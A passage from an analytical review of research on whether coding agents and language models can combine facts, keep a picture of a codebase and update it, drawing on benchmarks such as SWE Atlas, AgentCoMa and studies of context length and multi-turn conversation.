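They used a function's length to represent local difficulty. For system-level difficulty they used its harmonic centrality, which is high when many other functions depend on it through short chains of calls:

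H(f) = Σ 1 / dist(f′, f)

The sum covers every other function f′ that calls f directly or through other functions, and dist is the number of calls in the shortest chain from f′ to f. Suppose each file in the order-import program contains one main function. The function in `runner.py` calls `validate` directly, and those in `upload.py` and `feed.py` are two calls away, so `validate` scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The function in `quantity.py`, which only `upload.py` calls, scores 1.

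When the agents rebuilt deleted functions, a function's length mattered more than its centrality. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, which would lower an even chance to about 31%. The same increase in centrality cut the odds by about 20%, which would lower an even chance to about 44%. Adding centrality to a statistical model that used only length barely improved its fit, from 0.216 to 0.221 on a common measure.

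This result doesn't fit well with the idea that integration is the main barrier, but centrality is a poor measure of how much integration a task requires. A function can be easy to write even if many parts of a program call it. The agents also still had the deleted function's description, which could tell them what it should do without studying its callers. In the order-import program, `validate` has the higher centrality score, but someone who knows its two rules could rebuild it without opening `feed.py`.

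Tasks with planted bugs were different because the agent first had to find the bugs. Once a model had identified a corrupted function, it succeeded in 59% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, so finding the fault was a large part of the problem. When Hariharan and colleagues planted four related bugs at once, o4-mini solved none of the tasks, even with 32 tool calls and eight chances to test a repair.

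These results are dated. The main models were o4-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which their makers have long since replaced, and the default limit of 16 tool calls is very low by current standards. More calls and attempts helped o4-mini, and helped it more with central functions than with long ones, so some of the system-level difficulty may have come from too little chance to explore.

### Two easy steps in one question

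Neither benchmark measures whether an agent can handle the parts of a problem separately. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, but with everyday questions instead of code. Each question combines one commonsense choice with one arithmetic step. For example, a lab can prepare 140 viral or 200 bacterial samples a day, and needs 4,200 samples to test a flu vaccine. The model has to recognise that flu is a virus and then divide 4,200 by 140 to get the number of days. *AgentCoMa* also tests each step separately.

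On average, 16 representative models got both separate steps right on 80% of questions but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. Errors in the individual steps can't easily explain this gap, because the 80% already excludes questions on which a model failed either step. People showed no such drop, scoring 79% on the separate steps and 83% on the combined questions. The greater length of the combined questions wasn't the main cause either. When the researchers added unneeded numbers to the common-sense step, most models' accuracy fell somewhat, but much less than it did on the combined questions.

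The loss almost disappeared when both steps required the same kind of reasoning. It was below one percentage point on an older set of two-step arithmetic problems and about one point on a set of two-step factual questions. The models could evidently join two steps but had trouble mixing two types of reasoning. Alazraki and colleagues found that in two small models, the neurons active on combined questions overlapped substantially with those active on arithmetic and very little with those active on common sense.

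Another possible explanation is that the models didn't notice that the question required a choice. The separate common-sense question asks for the choice explicitly, while the combined one asks only for a number. If so, the models failed to recognise a step, rather than failing to join its result to the next one. Similarly, a coding agent might be able to say, if asked, that the partner shops record returns as negative quantities, but not think of this while adding a check for numbers below zero.

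The experiment shows a good way to study integration, but it gives little direct evidence about current coding agents. The models had no tools and no code to read. The main results cover 61 open-weight models, all now old and many of them small. The best of these on the combined questions, Llama 3.3 70B, still lost 17 points. A small additional test of commercial models included none newer than o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are also out of date.

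### Explaining a system by running it

For newer agents with a full set of tools, the closest test is Codebase QnA, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, it has 124 tasks from 11 public projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Professional engineers wrote the questions, on topics such as how a system's parts interact, why it behaves strangely and what a newcomer needs to know. An agent has to explore the code, run the software to see how it behaves, and write an explanation. It may write temporary scripts, but it fails automatically if it leaves the code changed.

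In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), experts listed the specific claims that a complete answer to each question must contain, with an average of 10.5 claims per question. A language model checks the agent's answer against each claim separately. The agent passes only if its answer satisfies every claim, and there is no partial credit.

GPT-5.5 led the May 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* with 45.4%, using OpenAI's Codex harness. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Claude Code, and Gemini 3 Flash came last with 8.2% in mini-SWE-agent. Raghavendra and colleagues report 40.3% for the newer Opus 4.7. By August 2026 the highest score had reached 52.7%, according to Mercor's *SWE Atlas* page. In July, Scale Labs raised the step limit in mini-SWE-agent from 250 to 500 for newer models, so later scores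 in that harness aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe a question about SimpleLogin, a service that hides people's email addresses behind aliases. The agent had to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. It integrated the evidence well, connecting the misdirected replies to the code that looks up contacts and to a missing database rule, but it failed the task because it never tested a reply that matched no contact. Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but tested only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code.

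The GPT models generally failed by leaving things out. The Claude models' most common fault, at 46%, was explaining the code when the question called for evidence from running it. Opus 4.6 sorted the failed claims into these categories. Neither kind of failure shows that an agent had the necessary facts but couldn't combine them. The questions are also deliberately underspecified, so an agent can leave out a required claim because it interprets the question too narrowly.

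### Small errors or a failure to combine

As in the class-merging task, small independent errors can add up to a low score even if an agent has no special difficulty in combining facts. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 20 steps of a task right 36% of the time. This is close to what Li and colleagues saw for most models when a value depended on more than 20 outside variables. The match may be a coincidence, since a variable is not a step, but it shows that the decline they measured could occur even if models had no particular difficulty combining facts. The same applies to the four planted bugs in Breakpoint. The highest success rate Hariharan and colleagues report is 55%, on the easiest tasks. An agent that fixed each of four independent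 bugs at that rate would fix all four only 9% of the time, and less often if the bugs were harder.

The rule for passing Codebase QnA has a particularly strong effect of this kind. With 10.5 independent claims per question, an agent would need to satisfy about 93% of claims to reach GPT-5.5's score of 45%, while an agent that satisfied 79% would score about 8%, like Gemini 3 Flash. A large difference in the published score could therefore come from a much smaller difference in how often agents get each claim right. These percentages are only illustrations, because real claims aren't independent and one misunderstanding can make several of them wrong.

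Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether a model fails consistently or only sometimes. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models are two to three times as likely to pass a task at least once in three attempts as to pass it every time. Across all three kinds of task in SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of single attempts and passed 29.2% of tasks all three times. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have passed only about 8% of tasks all three times. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, it would have passed 43.5% all three times. The actual figure is between these two, so some failures are inconsistent, but many recur on the same tasks. The recurring failures could come from an inability to combine facts, or from some tasks having more steps where the model can make a mistake.

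A better test would ask an agent about each fact separately and then ask a question that requires all of them, as Alazraki and colleagues did, but with code and current agents. Researchers could first ask separately where `feed.py` sends its orders, where `runner.py` gets its stages and what `stages.json` lists. If the agent answered each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right 86% of the time. Researchers would then ask whether a check in `validate` stops a bad partner order, and use the trajectory to confirm that the agent had opened all three files. A score near 86% would suggest that errors on individual facts explain the failures. A much lower score, with the same wrong conclusion on most attempts, would be evidence that the agent had the facts and failed to combine them.

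## Whether failures come from missing facts or from misusing facts that are present

Mohammadi and colleagues controlled which facts a model had when it wrote an edit, to find out how much its success depended on having them. Their results strongly support the missing-facts explanation on constructed tasks. But in other experiments, models had every fact they needed and still did worse as the text or the conversation grew.

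### Counting the facts an edit needs

Mohammadi and colleagues describe a task as a graph whose nodes are facts that matter to the patch, such as a function's name, a test, a configuration value or a written rule. An edge joins two facts if changing or relying on one requires the other to stay consistent with it. In the order-import program, an edge joins the entry `rules.validate` in `stages.json` to the function's name in `rules.py`, because renaming the function would break the entry. Neither file imports the other, so a map of imports would miss this link.

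Each edit needs only part of the graph, and that part is the set C in the formula for coherence debt, |C ∖ (R ∪ K)|. The debt can change during a run because new text enters the context R and the harness drops old text, while parametric memory K stays the same.

Suppose an agent is about to add the check for negative quantities to `validate`, and needs five facts to be sure that the check will work on both routes:

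| Required fact | Where the agent has it |
|---|---|
| `runner.py` takes its stages from `stages.json` | Context: it has read `runner.py` |
| `validate` turns away an order by raising an error | Context: it has read `rules.py` |
| Python can load a module from a name stored as text | Parametric memory |
| `stages.json` lists `rules.validate` | Neither |
| `feed.py` passes partner orders to `runner.py` | Neither |

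Context and memory cover three of the five facts, so the debt is 2. The agent may still write the right check by luck, because a debt above 0 only means there is a risk of error. An agent can also fail when the debt is 0.

### Withholding facts and supplying them

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries, one each for Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, with rules for moving code from version 1 to version 2. In the Python library, for example, `Schema` becomes `kestrix.Model` and `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`. Each migration had three files to edit and 12 requirements that a script could check. Models from seven families attempted the migrations, given only a description of the task and no files or tools. All 154 attempts scored 0 out of 12.

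When the researchers then put the change log and the old source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. They regard the contrast mainly as calibration. That seems right, because a model can't guess invented rules and ought to follow rules it has just read.

Even with every rule in the prompt, 87 of the 300 attempts missed at least one of the 12 requirements. Some of these may be scoring errors, because the script looks for particular pieces of text and there is more than one valid way to write the Go code. Any real errors are failures to use a fact that was in the prompt.

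Another set of tasks measured what each missing fact costs. Each task had eight groups of three Python files, and each group depended on a random number stored in one place. Four tests checked each group, making 32 in all. The researchers withheld some of the numbers, either by deleting the file that held them or by replacing it with an empty stub of the same length. Both methods gave the same medians over six attempts:

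| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Failures rise linearly, because each missing number causes its own four tests to fail and no others. Extra effort didn't make up for the missing numbers. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld half the numbers from five combinations of model and harness, every combination lost about half the work, even though the most expensive had processed 12.5 times as much text as the cheapest when nothing was withheld.

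The design partly explains this result. The groups are independent and nobody can guess a random number, so a careful agent would score exactly on the line. The experiment also shows that a gap in one group didn't harm the agent's work on the others, but only when the gaps were spread at random. When the broken groups came first, the agent encountered two of them, assumed the rest were broken too, and stopped.

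Facts in real programs depend on each other more. An agent with no information about `stages.json` might put the check, its test and its documentation in the wrong places, so that one missing fact causes several errors.

### Distance within the context

In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, a fact early in a long prompt was as useful to models as one next to the edit. The prompt gave the required number, then irrelevant filler, then the instruction to use the number. Claude Sonnet, working with tools, scored 24 out of 24 at every distance up to 128,000 characters (roughly 32,000 tokens). When the number was omitted, it scored 0 out of 24. Two smaller models from DeepSeek and Qwen, working without tools, also had perfect scores with up to 200,000 characters of filler.

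Seven long runs gave a similar result. An agent read 16 coding rules and then completed up to 96 unrelated tasks. It followed all the rules throughout without rereading them, while its context grew to about 140,000 tokens.

Perfect scores can hide small effects, and these tasks require little more than recalling a number or a rule. In a harder version, Qwen had to do arithmetic with the number and solved only 8% to 19% of the tasks. Distance still made no clear difference, and the best result came with 32,000 characters of filler. Qwen had scored perfectly on the easier version, so it could evidently find the number, but it usually failed to use the number correctly. Coherence debt was 0, so it can't account for these failures.

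### A familiar library under new names

Pydantic is a popular Python library for checking data, and models have seen a lot of code that uses it. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to move two applications from Pydantic version 1 to version 2, working from memory, and scored the results with 79 tests. In 32 of 36 attempts, the code passed the same 53 tests.

They then renamed the library without changing its behaviour, so `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. With the new names, 66 of 70 attempts, from seven model families, passed the same 24 tests. These tests cover the ordinary wiring of an application, which looks much the same in many projects. The code failed where it needed the library's own rules for validators and settings.

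The models could therefore use much of what they had learned about Pydantic only under its usual names. This result is consistent with both pattern matching and missing facts. The models had no files to inspect, so they had little chance to detect that `valirex` worked like a library in their training data.

The identical results might mean that all seven families had memorised the same part of the library, or they might come from import failures. Mohammadi and colleagues mention that heavily renamed code often fails to import, and that every attempt that fails this way gets the same score. If one wrong name stops a file from loading, attempts with quite different mistakes could fail the same 55 tests.

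A finer-grained experiment avoids this problem by counting names in the code instead of tests passed. The researchers renamed 5, 10 or all 19 names in a set from Pydantic, in 52 attempts. Models used the new name consistently for 30% of the changed names when five were changed, and for 18% when 10 or 19 were. Mixing of old and new names rose from 8% with five changed to 35% with 10 and 39% with 19.

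Mohammadi and colleagues interpret this as memory overriding the names that the models had been given. If they are right, the result counts against part of their own account, which treats context and memory as interchangeable sources of facts. In this case the context supplied the current name but memory supplied an outdated one that interfered with it, and their formula has no term for a wrong fact.

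The 300 attempts with supplied rules can't show whether failures here come from missing facts or from pattern matching, because they used the invented libraries, for which models had no learned patterns to override.

### Does following a supplied rule show a task model?

When an agent reads that `Schema` becomes `kestrix.Model` and makes the change throughout a file, it is following a rule that already specifies the edit. A good search-and-replace script could make much of the change, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can reward imitation. Success is therefore evidence that the agent has a model of the edit, but not that it has a model of the program, as with the agents that wrote scripts to edit long chains of functions.

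The five facts about the order-import program describe how the code works but don't include the edit itself, so the agent has to work out that the check belongs in `validate`. If someone told the agent to put the check there because both routes pass through `validate`, it could succeed with a much smaller working model of the task, since the person who wrote the instruction would have already worked out where the check belongs.

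Mohammadi and colleagues recognise that supplying the facts in advance requires knowing which approach the agent will take. They constructed tasks that fix the approach from the start, and they don't claim that supplying facts would work as well for a vague problem report. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a clearly specified change once they have the details, but weak evidence about whether agents can work out which change to make.

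### Real projects

Nobody can list every fact that an agent needs in a real project, so Mohammadi and colleagues tried to estimate debt from what agents read. For each edit, they took the files linked to the edited file by imports and calculated the share that the agent had recently opened. On SWE-bench Verified, this measure had an AUC of about 0.49 over 122 trajectories, so it predicted success no better than chance. They had dropped an earlier version that scored above 0.92 only because it used information about the outcome.

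Mohammadi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may know these famous projects so well that reading matters less, or imports may be a poor guide to the facts needed for an edit. The second is plausible, since imports revealed only 40% of the links in tasks the researchers built themselves. Either way, the account has no direct support from real projects yet. Several smaller experiments on placing irrelevant text and dividing work among agents have only 3 to 12 attempts per condition, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

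*StateTape* (2026) measures this more directly. Its benchmark uses Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 long tasks and labels what the agent has in its context and what it needs at chosen points in a run. It concludes that the two differ greatly. This supports the idea that missing facts are a problem in real work, but an agent can still read what it lacks during a task.

Other evidence suggests that supplying more facts would not help much. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving two agents a project's written guidance, in 288 scored runs on 17 real tasks. No method measurably changed how often the agents succeeded. The paper attributes the failures to weak implementation skill, not to a lack of knowledge that a guidance file could supply. However, the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points, and a guidance file may contain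 nothing that a particular task needs. With the invented libraries, by contrast, the prompt contained exactly the rules that the script checked.

Agents also fail after finding what they were looking for. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which agents had identified the file that needed changing in 72% to 81% of failed runs. These agents may still have lacked other facts they needed.

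*Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports 97 runs in which an agent wrote a nearly correct edit and then spoiled it. These failures are harder to explain by missing facts, because an agent that has written the right code evidently had the facts. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that such failures could refute their account.

### Longer inputs with every fact present

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that input length alone can hurt performance, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems, and separately checked whether each model could still recite the original problem word for word. With 30,000-token inputs, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

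Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the filler, and when they moved the information to just before the question, so distraction by irrelevant text doesn't fully explain the drop. More work can't explain it, because the problem itself never changed.

However, most of the large drops were in small models. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score of 68.3 by 3.1 points and a Gemini model's score of 86.0 by 1.8 points. All of these models are also old now. The results are therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but a poor guide to its size in current coding agents.

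*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 real repair tasks selected from SWE-bench Verified. Each model received 64,000 tokens of code, including every file the repair had to change, and had to write the patch in a single answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none. GPT-5-nano had solved 31% when working as an agent with tools, even though it had to find the files itself.

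This result may not contradict the missing-facts explanation, although it first appears to. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, which are errors an agent can catch by trying to apply its patch. Raju and colleagues also ran the single-answer test only at 64,000 tokens, so the result can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having no tools and only one attempt.

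The agents' successful runs typically stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and longer runs failed more often. Raju and colleagues caution that hard tasks could cause both the length and the failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) supports this caution. It found that the link between a run's length and its success changes direction depending on whether one controls for the agent or for the task's difficulty.

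*WitnessGym* (2026) provides some evidence on a newer model. Agents had to write a test that exposes a bug, and were given information about the program's execution. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when this information was short and 52% when it was long. All 400 cases involved the same type of bug, a reversed condition. But a longer execution also gives the agent more steps to reconstruct before it can trigger the bug, so the drop probably reflects the extra reasoning required as well as the extra text.

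### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Conversation creates a different problem, because a model may answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model could attempt an answer at any time. As a control, they gave models all the pieces at once as a list. The table shows average scores for writing Python functions.

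| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived one piece at a time. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since models given all the pieces together in a list scored about 95% as well as they did with the original. The models could often still do the task. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the best and worst runs on the same instruction now differed by about 50 points.

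Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on those solutions after the user had supplied the real requirements. When the user repeated every piece of the instructions in a final message, GPT-4o's average score over four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces as a list at the start.

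In both conditions, the latest message contained every requirement, yet the model did about 14 points worse when that message followed the earlier conversation. This suggests that performance doesn't depend only on whether the facts are present. The model's own mistaken drafts were still in the context, and they seem to have affected the final answer.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering a user rather than exploring a codebase. The weakness may also be mostly a habit of answering too soon. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training could largely close the gap for five small open models, using the answers the models themselves gave when the instructions were complete.

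### Repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a later experiment that looks similar but measures how much of a document survives repeated editing. Nineteen models edited documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each edit was paired with one that reversed it, such as splitting a ledger into one file per category and then merging the files. After ten pairs, a model that made no mistakes would have returned the original document, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

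The model made each edit in a new session with the whole document in its context, so it wasn't losing track of a long conversation. Its errors stayed in the document, so after it wrote a wrong figure in the ledger, the next edit started without the correct one. But the model had all the information it needed when it made the original mistake. About 80% of the damage came from a few edits that each lost at least ten points, rather than from many small errors.

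Scores were lower on longer documents, even before errors could build up. After a single pair of edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. A longer document also has more content to reorganise, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length. Removing related but unnecessary documents also raised GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits, from 71.5 to 77.8.

Python was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved the code without loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coding agents will gradually corrupt ordinary source files, though it may be more relevant to other project files, such as data and documentation. Tools did not help in these tests. A basic harness that could run code lowered GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 68.3.

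### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how the model has to use a fact. In the tests of distance, it mostly had to find a number and write it down. Exposing a bug or reorganising a ledger takes much more reasoning, and the amount usually grows with the length of the material. Qwen's poor arithmetic results fit this explanation, since making the task harder lowered its performance far more than adding filler did.

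The kind of surrounding text also matters. Filler is easy to ignore, but a model's own wrong draft looks relevant because it answers the same question. Mohammadi and colleagues found a hint of this in a small experiment. Irrelevant text in separate documents did no visible harm, but irrelevant code inside the files that agents had to edit reduced Claude's successes from 2 of 3 attempts to 1 of 6, and Codex's from 2 of 3 to 2 of 6.

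Neither difference explains why blank space hurt the models that Du and colleagues tested. Their problems were harder than copying a number, but they were the same at every length. Some of the effect may be a weakness of older and smaller models. Length may also interfere with reasoning but not with recall, and a test that only requires copying wouldn't detect that.

Mohammadi and colleagues propose an experiment that could help settle this. Researchers would copy an agent's run just before an edit. In different copies, they would omit a required fact, put it early in the context, put it near the end, or repeat it, adding irrelevant text to keep the lengths equal. They could also vary how much the agent has to work out. In the order-import program, some agents would get only the five facts, while others would also be told to put the check in `validate`. If a longer context harmed only the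 agents that had to decide where to put the check, length would be impairing their reasoning about the program, not their ability to follow a rule.

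## Whether agents keep and update their picture of a codebase

A coding agent learns about a project a few files at a time, and the project may change while it works. The agent therefore has to keep its task model throughout the run and update it when it finds new evidence. Researchers ask agents to describe the codebase at intervals to test whether they keep the model, and alter something partway through to test whether they update it.

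### A map every three actions

Sapunov generated three small Python codebases, so he knew exactly how their parts fit together. Each has 27 to 30 modules (files) with 70 to 84 links between them, and passes data through a series of stages, much as the order-import program does. Many of the files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`. The agent can take 20 actions, each of which opens a file, searches for text or looks up a function's description. After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent for a reported map, which lists the files, their purposes, the links between them, the rules the code follows and the parts the agent hasn't explored. Reporting doesn't count as one of the 20 actions.

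Sapunov scores the links in each map in three ways. Precision is the share of reported links that really exist. Recall is the share of real links that the agent reported. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the order-import program has five links and an agent reports four, three of which are correct. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.67. An agent that listed every possible link would have low precision, and one that reported only the link it was surest of would have low recall, so neither would get a high F1.

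The table shows average scores for the final maps of six models and three simple scripts that follow fixed rules.

| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Files opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 | 13 |
| Script: configuration files first | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 13 |
| Script: random files | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 13 |
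| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 | 11 |
| Script: follow the imports | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 12 |

Only two models beat the best script, and the other four did worse than a script that opens files at random. The agents saw only about half of each codebase, so some of the links they missed were in files they never opened. Claude reported 56% of all import links, while the random script, which records every import in the 13 files it opens, found 55%. Claude's map was therefore probably quite complete for the files it had read.

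Of the links that don't appear as imports, GPT-5.3-Codex found roughly 40% and Claude 34%, but the rates varied widely by kind of link. Both models found all 19 links that run through a configuration file, like the one from `runner.py` to `rules.py`. The script that reads configuration files first also found all 19, so finding them may depend more on a sensible search order than on deep understanding. No model found more than 18% of the links in which one file calls a function in another. For links in which one file's output becomes another's input, GPT-5.3-Codex found 31%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 50% and Claude none.

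The low figure for function calls may be partly due to labelling. When an import and a function call link the same two files, the agent has to list the pair twice, once under each label. An agent that listed it only once may still have understood the connection.

### Maps that shrink

Some models' maps of the codebase got worse as the models explored. Gemini 2.5 Pro's map had an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions, but its next map dropped 12 correct links. Gemini 3 Flash reported only the three to five files it had looked at most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro added links steadily on one codebase and ended with none on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than 2.5 Pro, never lost a correct link, so a larger model doesn't necessarily keep a steadier map.

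In these runs, the agent's earlier maps stayed in its context, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could still read its own list of the 12 links when it dropped them. Missing facts therefore don't explain the loss. Sapunov suggests that the model may treat each request as an instruction to summarise the codebase from scratch instead of updating what it wrote before. If so, the model may have lost very little, and only its report was incomplete. Asking it about one of the dropped links would help to settle this, as would checking whether it reopened files it had already read.

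### Writing the map down

Sapunov also tested whether writing maps helps an agent keep track of the code. In one version, the harness prompted the agent for a single map at the end. In another, it prompted the agent for a map every three actions but deleted each one from the context afterwards.

| Reports during exploration | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Every three actions, kept in context | 0.676 | 0.469 |
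| None until the end | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Every three actions, deleted afterwards | 0.464 | 0.401 |

Earlier maps seem to have helped GPT-5.3-Codex a good deal. They made no real difference to Gemini's score for links, but its score for finding the code's rules rose from 0.273 to 0.516. Sapunov noticed that the maps also changed what an agent did next. On one codebase, after a more detailed request exposed gaps in its map, GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more of the stage files, and its F1 was 0.636 instead of 0.392.

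Asking an agent for a map therefore partly creates the picture the map is meant to measure. A coding agent doing ordinary work may get no such requests, so 0.538 is probably the better estimate of what GPT-5.3-Codex keeps on its own. The script that opens files at random also scored 0.538.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. An agent whose maps are deleted should explore much like one that never wrote any, because a deleted map no longer takes up context. Sapunov attributes the gap of 0.074 between the two to the attention and context used in producing the maps, but it may be mostly chance. If it is, the gain of 0.138 from keeping the maps is also rather uncertain.

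### Exploring or receiving the files

An agent's map can be poor because it chose the wrong files or because it understood the right ones badly. To separate these, Sapunov borrowed a comparison from *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models explore simulated rooms and report where the objects are. He gave two models the code in four ways:

| How the model gets the code | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
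|---|---|---|
| It chooses its own actions | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| It receives every file at once | 0.457 | 0.696 |
| It receives the best-connected files, one at a time | 0.737 | 0.641 |
| It receives the record of an earlier exploration | 0.665 | 0.561 |

Gemini did much better when given every file, as expected if it explores badly. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, and Sapunov suggests that 27 to 30 files at once were too many for it. However, models given every file wrote only one map, while models that explored wrote several and could build on them. It is fairer to compare against exploring agents that also wrote only one map, at the end. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.538 that way, which shrinks its advantage from exploring from 0.219 to 0.081, less than the variation between codebases. Gemini scored 0.480 with a single final map, so its result barely changes.

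The last row should show how much choosing actions lowers a model's score, since a model that receives a record has no actions to choose. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same either way, so choosing actions apparently had little effect on it. Gemini scored 0.092 higher with the record, and Sapunov suggests that choosing actions may have competed with its reasoning about the code. But the record Gemini received came from GPT-5.3-Codex's exploration. GPT-5.3-Codex may have opened more useful files, and the result for the best-connected files shows that a better selection helps Gemini. Giving Gemini a record of its own exploration would separate these two explanations.

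In the simulated rooms, the models did consistently worse when they explored for themselves than when they read a record made by a script. With text descriptions of the rooms, GPT-5.2 averaged 72.0% on questions about the layout after exploring and 90.4% after reading the record. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often stopped exploring before it had seen enough.

### How far to trust a reported map

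Sapunov describes his results as preliminary. He worked alone, ran each model once on each codebase, and used only one kind of architecture. The gap of 0.012 between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude is far too small to rank them. The larger differences, such as the one between Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, are more likely to be real, but they may reflect how well a model fills in a form as much as how well it understands code.

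The scoring treats extra detail as strictly as missing detail, so a link that names a class as well as its file gets no credit. Sapunov judged only two of 40 wrong links from Gemini 2.5 Flash to be inventions. Nearly half of the 40 came from confusing the types of link.

The wording of the request affected scores just as much. When Sapunov rewrote it after an early round, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.564 to 0.676. With the old wording, the model would have finished slightly below the best script. Scores changed more on the rules he had planted in each codebase, such as a ban on one file importing another. Every model scored zero on these until he defined the terms and added worked examples. Claude then scored 0.778 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.739, under more lenient matching.

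Zhang and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of a model's reported map was related to its performance. In the text version of the rooms, the correlation between map accuracy and success on later questions was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. The maps therefore carry some information, but their accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in success. The models also did slightly worse when they had to write out a map before answering. The maps probably left out information the models had, and the same may be true for coding agents.

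### Replacing an old belief

Sapunov designed a test of whether agents revise their picture of a codebase when the code changes and they then see evidence of the change. In a useful control, the agent sees similar evidence but the code hasn't changed, which is meant to catch agents that revise too readily. In a post about the benchmark, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, he says he has not yet run these experiments.

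Zhang and colleagues did run such a test in their simulated rooms. After a model had finished exploring, they moved or turned four of the 12 objects and sent it back to find what had changed. With text descriptions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified about 98% of the changes and kept an object's old direction in only 5.5% and 7.9% of cases, respectively. With images, they kept the old direction in 68.9% and 51.1% of cases.

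Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia", and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports the same weakness in other agents that act in simulated environments. With images, though, the models were also bad at seeing which way an object faced, and a model that can't see that a chair has turned has no clear evidence against its old belief. The models revised their beliefs well with text, which is closer to a coding agent's situation. Their job was easier in one respect, because their task was to look for changes, while nobody tells a coding agent in the middle of a repair that `stages.json` has changed.

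Models can also give outdated information when the new information is in the text in front of them. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models conversations and logs in which the same item changes value several times, then asked for the current value. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled long texts well when they had no changes but did worse as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right item. When Qwen or Llama gave an old value, linear probes could usually still recover the current one from the hidden states, so these models had kept the update but failed to select it.

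Repeating an old value made this worse. When one appeared again just before the question, Qwen answered with an old value in at least three quarters of cases. Some of these dialogues might have read as if the user was changing back to the old value, but errors remained when the text explicitly marked it as out of date. A coding agent can face the same problem, since its context may hold several copies of a file from before and after an edit.

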